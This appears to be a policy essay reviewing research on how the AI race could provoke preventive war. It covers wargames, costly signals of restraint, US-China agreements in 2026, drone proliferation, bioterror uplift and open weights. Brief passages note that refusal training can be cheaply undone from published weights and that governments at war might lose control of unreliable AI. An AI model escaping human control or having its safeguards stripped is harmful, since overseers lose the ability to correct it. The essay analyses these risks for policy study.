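As an important exception, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself explosively. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted such a risk to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The comparison supports the idea that leaders will run great risks over a shift in power. But the United States began with a naval blockade and ended with a deal, and the Soviet Union could remove the missiles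 in a way both sides could check, whereas it is much harder for a government to show that it has given up an algorithm.

AI seems more likely to contribute to fighting between the United States and China through a war over Taiwan. China claims the island, which supplies most of the leading AI chips, as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to existing tension and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Fearon thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on Taiwan. However, he notes that those forces are already dangerously exposed to Chinese missiles and that the United States could do a lot to protect them.

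Once a war over Taiwan had begun, attacking AI projects elsewhere would also be a smaller escalation. Delaney remarks that Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting. A war over Taiwan would have several causes, and it would be very difficult to say how much AI had contributed, since China claimed Taiwan long before AI chips were made there.

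### What simulated crises show

RAND has run exercises on how American officials might react to a sudden change in the AI race. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has held hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners. In the "Day After AGI" series, participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

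*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. At the start, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players discuss options from their staff and recommend a course to the president.

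They first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to assess frontier AI for itself and to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They also argued about what was holding American companies back. Many favoured investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

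The players' recommendations followed from their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought that being first would be a big advantage favoured a more aggressive response, carried out faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

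This modestly supports Burdette and Demelash's claim that beliefs about speed and first-mover advantage create the pressure to attack. The support is only modest because choosing an aggressive policy in a seminar is very different from ordering an attack, and because RAND produced both the theory and the exercise. The more useful finding may be that officials given the same intelligence report recommended opposite policies, so a rival could not have predicted the American response without knowing which officials were taking part.

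The scenario is also already dated. American private investors put more than $200 billion into AI in 2025, so a programme of that size stands out less than it did when RAND designed the exercise. A government looking for a bid for dominance would have to distinguish it from many ordinary projects that cost just as much.

In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, China has an AI-based lead in cyber operations, so the players have to react to an existing advantage instead of one China might gain.

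In exercises like these, everyone plays an American official and a script sets China's actions. The exercises can show what questions Americans would ask, which options they would consider and which beliefs divide them, but not whether Chinese leaders would sabotage an American project, which is the main assumption behind MAIM, or how the two governments would react to each other's mistakes. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a tabletop exercise on cyber defence that CSIS held in July 2026. That exercise has a similar limit, since the players were members of two committees of the House of Representatives. Having American experts on China play the Chinese side would help a little, but they might share the other players' assumptions.

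A real attack on a data centre would be stronger evidence, but only if the attacker's motive was clear. In wartime, an army might hit a data centre because it supports the enemy's communications or government services, or because it is expensive and easy to reach. Many of the attacks on nuclear sites in Fuhrmann's survey also came during wars that had begun for other reasons. A peacetime strike on a site that trained frontier models would suggest that AI capability was the motive. So would a wartime strike on such a site if the attacker had passed over easier and more useful targets.

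## Can a leading state reassure those who are behind?

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it doesn't trust a much stronger rival to leave it alone. The leading state can respond by defending its data centres or threatening to retaliate. It could also try to remove the motive for the attack by making a believable promise not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how the United States might do this. Restraint here means that the United States would not threaten another country's survival, even if AI made that easy.

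A promise to respect a rival's survival is fairly narrow, because a declining state may fight even if it does not fear invasion. If China received such a promise, its leaders would still not know what would happen to their claim to Taiwan or their share of world trade.

### Why promises about a future lead are weak

Patell and Guest identify two reasons to doubt such a promise. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the United States' behavior now, while other countries can still hurt it, is poor evidence of how it would behave once they no longer could. The second is that a fixed penalty for breaking the promise shrinks relative to a growing economy. If a country deposits 1% of its annual output as a bond, and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the bond is worth only 0.1% of output.

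The other reason is the type shift problem, which is that a state's intentions can change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may want more as their power grows. A rival could believe everything an American president said about American intentions and still worry about the next president.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government loses nothing by giving a private assurance, so an aggressive government can give one as easily as a peaceful government. Political scientists therefore look for signals that involve a loss for the sender. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of these signals, which is based on when the state bears the loss and whether its later behaviour changes the size of that loss.

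| Signal | When the state pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models refuse to help with attacks on other countries |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly audits of whether the models still refuse |
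| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its word | Chips or money held by a third country, which keeps them if the state attacks |

A public pledge constrains a government only if someone would punish it for breaking the pledge. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually respond to bad faith by refusing to make further deals, but a dominant country would need fewer deals.

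Congress could make a first strike harder to launch by requiring the president to consult it beforehand. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A law with that wording might not cover an AI-run attack, which could involve no soldiers and finish in a day. Patell and Guest also suggest telling more members of Congress about secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, though they warn that new rules for such weapons could alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that the weapons are on the way.

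#### How an aggressive state can imitate a restrained one

Patell and Guest compare the signals in a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and then chooses whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and using its advantage would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept up to 20 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the war and later gain the 50. It would therefore match any sunk cost a restrained leader would accept, so the rival would learn nothing. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

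Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the leader loses by them only if it attacks. Take an aggressive leader that would gain 50 by attacking once it is strong enough. If it would lose 40 by breaking a promise not to attack, it will make the promise, wait, and then attack for a net gain of 10. If it would lose 50 or more, it has no reason to attack, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. The rival still can't tell, since both aggressive and peaceful leaders make the promise.

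A promise would reveal that a leading state is aggressive only in an unusual case. The state would have to prefer war now to holding an advantage it couldn't use, perhaps because it was sure its rival would catch up, and breaking the promise would have to leave it at least 70 worse off.

A deposit deters an attack only if losing it would be a large enough penalty. If an aggressive government expected to gain lasting control over its rivals, it is hard to think of a deposit that would outweigh that gain. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This avoids having to decide when to return the deposit, after which the United States would be free to attack. But the United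 States could build so many chips at home that the ones abroad would hardly matter, or it could seize the ones abroad at the start of an attack.

The model also allows for a change of government. The rival attacks if the chance that a restrained leading state turns aggressive is greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from subjugation. If those losses are 10 and 100, any chance above 10% is enough. Patell and Guest conclude that a change of aims can undo a promise that would otherwise have worked. That seems right for a promise that works by revealing what the current government wants. A change of aims is less of a problem when the promise is backed by a large penalty, which would also restrain an aggressive successor unless it stood to gain more from breaking the promise than the penalty was designed to offset.

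#### Why doubt helps

These results apply to a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. A real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would gain it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy or subjugate others.

Suppose Chinese leaders put those probabilities at 50%, 60% and 40%. The chance of subjugation would then be 12%, just over the 10% at which China would attack in the example above. The United States could bring that chance down to 10% by persuading them that the last probability was 33% instead of 40%. If they were instead certain of the first two, it would have to persuade them that the last was only 10%. If they expected to catch up eventually, the reassurance would have to last only until then.

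Doubt does not always calm governments, because those with poor information may assume the worst. This fits Kreps's view that ambiguity is the main danger.

Whether a rival attacks depends as much on the harm it would suffer as on how likely it thinks subjugation is. A nuclear war could be almost as bad for the attacker as subjugation, so only near-certainty of being subjugated would justify risking one. Covert sabotage is much less dangerous for the attacker, and a rival might turn to it on far weaker suspicion. The United States could therefore reassure China enough to prevent a war but not enough to prevent Chinese hackers from sabotaging its data centres.

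### Taking the option away

A leading state could reassure others, whatever its power or aims, if it could make itself unable to attack them. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader's AI systems might lack the abilities needed to subjugate another country, such as designing radically new weapons, or might refuse to use such abilities even when their own government asked. AI companies already publish documents describing how their models should behave, and could add respect for sovereignty to them. Special hardware might enforce limits on what models can do, but it could take several years to develop.

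For now, such guarantees are not believable. Developers can't make their models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. The rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. An AI limited to peaceful science might still make discoveries that lead to weapons, or help to build a successor without the limits. Developers might try to make each generation of AI pass the limits on to the next, but that could make it harder to correct an AI that had gone wrong.

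A guarantee could also cover weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The shield would have to determine who had attacked first, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. A missile that switches itself off in a rival's airspace is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location, but it would also be useless for retaliation. A few such weapons would reassure nobody if the rest of the arsenal were unrestricted.

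### Other ways to avert an attack

In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller treats reassurance, like denial and punishment, as a way to deter attacks. Denial could mean hiding or fortifying AI facilities. Threatening punishment works better against open attacks than covert ones, because a country whose training run fails for unknown reasons may not know whom to punish, or even whether it was attacked.

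The Rideout strategy, proposed by Frelinger and Mueller, relies mostly on denial. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would try to survive whatever happened on the way to AGI and keep as many options as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The strategy has the advantage of not depending on what anyone believes about American intentions, but it doesn't reduce a rival's fear of American AI. If the rival adopted the same strategy, and kept a secure nuclear force and well-defended networks, it would have less to fear and less reason to attack.

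Michael Mazarr of RAND combines several approaches in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would use new AI capabilities with visible restraint. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and, most importantly, make its infrastructure and society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr models the strategy on the Cold War, when neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation.

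He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be much stronger in some fields than others, so no country would gain total superiority all at once. His strategy seems sound if he is right about the pace, because rivals can adjust their deal to gradual change, but that is also when their promises would be least needed. If progress were sudden, the country falling behind would have a strong reason to break its promise and attack.

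The promise not to attack that Mazarr describes mainly protects the leader, while the promise of restraint that Patell and Guest describe protects the country that is behind. The two countries could exchange these promises, but the country that is behind would give up its best chance to attack now in return for restraint it could not test until later.

Another option is to deliberately keep rivals close in capability. If the balance doesn't shift, the commitment problem doesn't arise. However, the historical evidence does not show that parity is reliably safer, and rivals who can't measure each other's AI would find it hard to stay level. American policy is instead to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military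 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Sharing benefits without sharing control

A leading state could make peace more attractive by sharing some of what AI produces with other countries while keeping the decisions to itself. Mueller includes technology sharing among the rewards it might offer, and Patell and Guest note that rivals would gain from American progress against disease.

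In the earlier bargaining example, the rising state's chance of winning a war jumps from 50% to 90%, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. If the declining state fights before the jump, it can expect the equivalent of 40% of the prize each year. A guaranteed share of at least 40% would therefore keep the peace, and the rising state could keep up to 60%, compared with the 40% it could expect from fighting now.

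A promise of future revenue has the same commitment problem it was supposed to solve, because the leader could break the promise after the jump. The other state could then expect only 8% of the prize from a war, so the leader could cut the other state's share to 8% without provoking one. The leader could even start a war itself, from which it could expect 72% of the prize.

Sharing capability instead of income reduces the power shift itself. In the example, peace becomes only just possible if sharing limits the leader's future chance of winning to about 58%, which means giving up about four-fifths of its expected gain in strength. Sharing is also risky, because a rival that used the technology better than expected might overtake the leader, which would then be the side with a reason to attack.

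| What the leader shares | Can it take the share back? | Does it arm the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Only by force, though they become outdated | Yes |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Somewhat, but the leader can monitor and block uses |
| Model weights | No | Yes, and others may copy them |
| Revenue | Yes, by stopping payment | Indirectly, since money buys weapons |
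| A security guarantee | Yes, by breaking its word | No |

Most of the gifts a recipient can rely on also make it stronger. That may be acceptable for an ally or a small country, but it is a serious objection to giving the same things to a rival. A country without frontier AI or nuclear weapons might value a security guarantee more than revenue, because the guarantee could reduce the need it feels for its own AI project. But the country would then depend on a protector whose promises might weaken as the protector grew more powerful.

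China offers AI help mainly to poorer countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). President Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Such offers may win China influence, but they do little to reduce the risk of preventive war, because the recipients were never likely to attack Chinese data centres.

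American chip sales to China come closer to sharing with a rival, although Washington doesn't present them as reassurance. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. A country that expects such restrictions has good reason not to rely on its rival's chips.

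### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the two governments have mainly covered accidents, misuse and human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little else happened until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the two countries would draw up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

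After the Beijing summit, both governments also said they wanted strategic stability. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

At a second summit, in Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council describing this in almost identical words, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

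Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

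Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

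These agreements could reduce misunderstandings. A quick warning might stop one government from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. But none of them limits how capable either country's AI may become, forbids attacks on AI projects, shares the benefits of AI, or restricts what a country could do with a decisive advantage, so they address private information much more than the commitment problem.

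Regular meetings might also help slightly with that, since Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy gives rivals new evidence about a leading state's aims. But the reassurance so far has been rather personal. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Chinese planners have to consider who might control American AI after him. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, and they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

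## What happens when capabilities spread to many states and armed groups?

If AI capabilities spread quickly, no country can stay far ahead of its rivals for long, which may reduce the danger of a monopoly. Their spread affects conflict in three ways, some of which make it more likely and others less likely.

First, diffusion can restore a balance of power between rivals. This lowers the risk of war if one side was about to attack and the new capability helps the other defend itself. However, a balance of power is not reliably safer than one side's dominance, and the stronger side may attack before its rival catches up. Second, diffusion can raise the risk of war by making a state or rebel group strong enough to fight when it was previously dissatisfied but too weak.

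Third, diffusion can give small groups the means to kill many people. This raises the risk of terrorism almost regardless of the balance of power between states, because an attack takes only one willing group among thousands, and a group with no territory has little to fear from retaliation. It could also lead to war between states if the victim blames a government for the attack.

### How a spreading weapon can provoke an attack

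*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) extends the simpler bargaining model, in which both states know when power will shift, to a case where a leader has a weapon and a follower has some chance of getting it each year. The leader can attack first, or accept concessions and wait.

Let *p* be the leader's chance of winning a war while only it has the weapon, and *r* its chance once both have it. War costs the leader and the follower fractions *c*₁ and *c*₂ of the prize every year. The follower's yearly chance of getting the weapon is λ, and both states value next year's prize at δ times this year's. The leader attacks if:

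**λδ(p − r − c₁ − c₂) > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c₁)**

The left side reflects what the leader stands to lose when the weapon spreads, minus the costs of war. The right side reflects the most the follower can offer for peace before then, which is the whole prize. In the table, δ is 0.9 and a leader with a monopoly would win a war 90% of the time.

| Leader's chance of winning once both have the weapon | Yearly cost of war to each side | Leader attacks if the follower's yearly chance of getting it is above |
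|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% of the prize | 11% |
| 60% | 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 15% | 28% |
| 70% | 10% | Never |

A big shift in power therefore doesn't cause war if it is unlikely to happen soon. Bas and Coe's clearest example of a shift that was both large and likely is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. European ships began trading guns to Maori tribes on the northern coast in the early 19th century. The first tribes to get muskets attacked those without them, knowing traders would soon reach other parts of the coast. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe infer from the circumstances that the armed tribes wanted to strike before their rivals had muskets too, but they could also have attacked simply because they expected to win.

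If the follower's chances improve over time, the leader may prefer to wait and attack only when the follower seems close to success. The follower then has a reason to hide its progress and may finish before the leader expects. Bas and Coe suggest that this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project, which American intelligence thought was years from success. The usual explanation is that the United States was too poorly armed to attack, but it rearmed within about two years once it decided to. Bas and Coe accept that their model can't show which explanation is right.

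War can also break out before either side has the weapon. If one state is much more likely to get it first, the other may prefer to fight before that happens. Bas and Coe apply this to the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel's nuclear programme was well ahead of Egypt's. On one reading of the evidence, which historians dispute, Israel struck Egypt's air force partly because it expected an Egyptian attack on its nuclear reactor.

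The follower is almost certain to catch up with any particular AI model, since Chinese and open-weight models trail by about half a year. In the table's first row, a leader whose technology is certain to spread would attack if it expected its chance of winning a war to fall by more than about 22 percentage points. Perhaps the main reason the spread of AI hasn't provoked such an attack is that no single generation of models has changed any country's chance of winning by nearly that much.

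Bas and Coe also argue that ignorance of the next technology makes war less likely, because most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because many leaders have heard that AGI could be decisive, even though nobody knows exactly what the next model will do.

### Armed drones as the nearest case

Armed drones resemble AI in that they have civilian uses, became cheap quickly and spread partly through ordinary commerce. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, including 58 that did so for the first time in 2025. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) cites a separate analysis of ACLED's data, which found that the number of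 non-state groups launching drone attacks rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. The two counts of armed groups cover different lengths of time, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

Rebels no longer need a state to supply them with drones. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, public information, improvised production and networks in which groups share what they learn. Schwartz and colleagues describe an engineer there who builds drones in a cave with a 3D printer and parts from Chinese commercial models.

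#### Wars between states and within them

In early research, the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann expected drones to matter little in wars between states because of the technology's limitations, Disanto (2016) reported. They also thought drones could make disputed borders safer by letting each side watch the other. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine, though that doesn't show that drones caused the war.

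Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make rebellion easier by giving weak groups cheap air power, make foreign intervention in civil wars easier because the intervening state risks no pilots, and make these wars longer because constant surveillance prevents surprise attacks.

Sudan fits the last two claims well. When the army's war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began, only the army had aircraft, but foreign drones then helped the RSF compete. Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drone technology, while the RSF gets its own through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED findings in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, seven times as many as the year before.

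Restoring the balance between two sides can also stop an attack. In Libya, the government in Tripoli defeated a rival army's offensive using Turkish drones, which the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* calls decisive. Drones can let a weaker side pressure a stronger one. *The drone revolution?* describes Yemen's Houthi rebels as an early case of a non-state group successfully coercing a state that had intervened against it, and suggests this can work when the two sides care about the conflict to different degrees.

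#### When drones change the balance

In *The Myth of the Gamechanger*, Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025) are more sceptical about the large, long-range drones that African governments have bought. They expect these drones to give a clear advantage only if the enemy has neither drones nor defences against them, fights in the open, and has nowhere to hide. Wars in Africa rarely meet all three conditions.

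In Mali, the government has such drones and the insurgents do not. Its drone strikes rose from 21 in the year to September 2023 to 48 the following year, yet after two years it had reported only one successful strike on an important target. The insurgents move in small groups over a huge area. About 60% of the people killed by drones were reportedly civilians, and civilian deaths can help insurgents recruit. Kurtz and colleagues found little evidence that drones had substantially changed the balance between the two sides.

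#### How much the evidence shows

The claim that drones cause civil wars to start is the weakest of the three. Schwartz and colleagues draw their evidence from wars that happened, so they can't show how often would-be rebels got drones and stayed at peace. Foreign supporters also often send money, weapons and soldiers along with drones, which makes it hard to isolate the drones' effect. The cases better support the claim that drones make intervention easier, since several governments have sent drones to wars in which they were unwilling to commit many troops.

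Statistical comparisons of countries with and without armed drones are difficult because countries don't get drones at random. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*, found that threats such as terrorism help explain which countries seek armed drones. They also found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain them after 2010. In a simple comparison, drones could therefore appear to cause the conflicts that led governments to buy them.

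The effect also depends on who has the drones. *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive?* examined 18 countries from 2001 to 2019 and found significantly less terrorism where governments had armed drone programmes. This finding concerns the spread of drones to states and may not apply when insurgents have them too.

Drones are an imperfect comparison for AI. Anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, but someone has to build and deliver every drone. Even so, a large model isn't useful as soon as it arrives, as a drone is, because it needs dozens of advanced chips and people who know how to use it.

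### Wider access to mass harm

Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he guesses that AI's most worrying effects on security will be wider access to weapons of mass destruction and what he calls mass subversion. He expects the main threats to come from individuals, non-state groups and groups with unclear ties to governments. AI could make biological and chemical terrorism easier, increase the risk of laboratory accidents, and perhaps give more groups access to radiological or even nuclear weapons.

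Fearon uses "mass subversion" to mean influence campaigns that spread so much distrust that a society can no longer act together, even against dangers everyone recognises. He notes that this was already happening with little help from AI. Such campaigns might contribute to civil conflict, but he is mainly concerned with whether governments can still function.

If the spread of AI capabilities leads to war between states, it will most likely do so through groups whose ties to governments are unclear. A government that suffers a biological attack may not know whether a foreign state helped. If thousands of people could have carried out the attack without a state's help, a guilty state can deny involvement more easily, and an innocent state will have more trouble proving it wasn't involved.

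#### How much AI helps non-experts

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 report in which the US Department of Homeland Security found that language models lowered the knowledge barriers for traditional biological agents. The department also expected that new or enhanced agents would still require experts at most stages. Models have improved a great deal since. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, although neither company had shown that the models would do so.

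Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to avoid detection. Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals have been available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks. They think AI differs from a manual because it can answer questions and help solve problems, and because a plotter who uses it doesn't have to ask other people, who might be informants.

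A National Academies report found that a group could carry out nuclear terrorism only if a state helped it, a state's controls failed, or a state collapsed. Fearon's concern therefore seems most justified for biological weapons, somewhat less for chemical weapons, and least for nuclear weapons.

#### Attack and defence in cyberspace

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can use the same models to look for the same flaws. In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment in such a contest can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

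Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each independently find a fraction *x* of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100*x*(1 − *x*) on average. That is nine flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds half, and nine again if each finds 90%.

The later advantage for defenders depends on their repairing the flaws they find. If software has 100 flaws and defenders fix only half of those they find, attackers have about 10 to use when each side finds 10%, 38 when each finds half, and 50 when each finds 90%. Attackers then keep gaining as AI improves. Large technology companies can probably repair their software fast enough to benefit from better AI, but hospitals, small governments and others with old systems may not be able to.

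### Could smaller wars draw in the great powers?

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, are much less important as a source of catastrophic risk. They examine whether these conflicts make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from people losing control of advanced AI.

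For each hypothesis they drew a causal model, broke it into factors where they could, and judged from past cases and published research whether each factor would rise. For example, they model direct escalation as a product of four factors:

**rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers take opposite sides × chance of escalation × chance that de-escalation fails**

They didn't put numbers into the formula. By a "likely" increase, they mean that a factor will probably go up, but not necessarily by much.

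#### Three routes to great-power war

The most direct way for a local conflict to draw in great powers is through their proxies and allies. For instance, Chinese pressure on Philippine ships in the South China Sea could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. Kempkey and colleagues worry that autonomous weapons could hit a great power's forces by mistake, and that faster decisions and AI-generated disinformation would leave less time and trust for diplomacy.

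Their claim that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time overlooks 1971, when the Soviet Union backed India and the United States sent an aircraft carrier in support of Pakistan. That crisis passed without a war between the superpowers, which is somewhat reassuring.

Smaller wars can also raise tension indirectly, as when military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia. And they can be testing grounds for weapons. Ukraine's Avengers system uses AI to search drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders.

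#### The Cold War record

The main evidence against the direct route is that dozens of proxy wars between 1945 and 1991 never led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but crisis management was good or lucky. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. These false alarms show that the Cold War was dangerous in general, but they don't show that proxy wars caused the danger.

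The risk could also have been considerable even if no proxy war became a superpower war. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 7% chance of becoming one, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. The record of zero also excludes the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea. That war began between two small states with powerful patrons, which makes it the best historical example for the hypothesis.

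#### Terrorism and loss of control

The paper models the expected harm from terrorism as the rate of attempts multiplied by their chance of success and the harm they do. Its strongest argument is that people learn practical skills in war zones that they can't download. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about drones, though this can't explain the earlier rise. Human skill, rather than AI, has spread so far, so Kempkey and colleagues expect attacks to succeed more often but are less sure that they will become more destructive.

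The argument about losing control of AI is the most speculative. Governments at war might rush to deploy unreliable AI, give it more authority as officials die or flee, and struggle to notice its failures. They might also become more cautious, since a weapon that malfunctions in battle could be disastrous.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support treating smaller wars as unimportant. They don't conclude that these wars are as dangerous as great-power war, whose risk they never estimate. All the routes they describe depend on capable AI reaching smaller states and armed groups. The case for studying these conflicts is convincing, but the paper gives little help in deciding how much attention to shift away from the United States and China.

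### Open models and export controls

Governments and companies have some control over how far AI spreads. Publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to anyone with the hardware to run it, while export controls on chips slow the spread of AI to particular countries. These two policies have different effects on rivalry and misuse.

#### Open weights

Open weights narrow the gap in models but not in computing power. A country with few chips can start from a strong model, but it can't run as many copies of it as the United States can.

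Releasing a model openly may be less provocative than helping one rival. Bas and Coe advise powerful states to change their arms transfers slowly, avoid revealing changes in advance, and match what the other side's patron supplies. A public release follows the last piece of advice, because both rivals get the same model on the same day. But the release is sudden and cannot be reversed, and it still favours the rival with more chips or better engineers.

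The stronger objection to publishing a model's weights is the risk of misuse. A company that sells access to its model can watch for dangerous requests and cut off a customer, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights. In 2026 this became a dispute about Chinese models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Bessent argues for keeping America's lead, while Xi argues for wider access.

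Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. Removing such material probably leaves much of a model's hacking ability intact, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data should be harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, because the model has less hidden knowledge to recover. But someone with the right data could still add the knowledge back through further training. The method may work better for biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised, though that is conjecture.

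#### Export controls

Export controls mainly affect the gap between states, because they limit how many systems a rival can train and run, and so how quickly it can catch up. In Bas and Coe's model, the leader has less reason to attack when the follower is catching up more slowly. But the controls may also convince the follower that it will fall further behind, which gives it more reason to act early.

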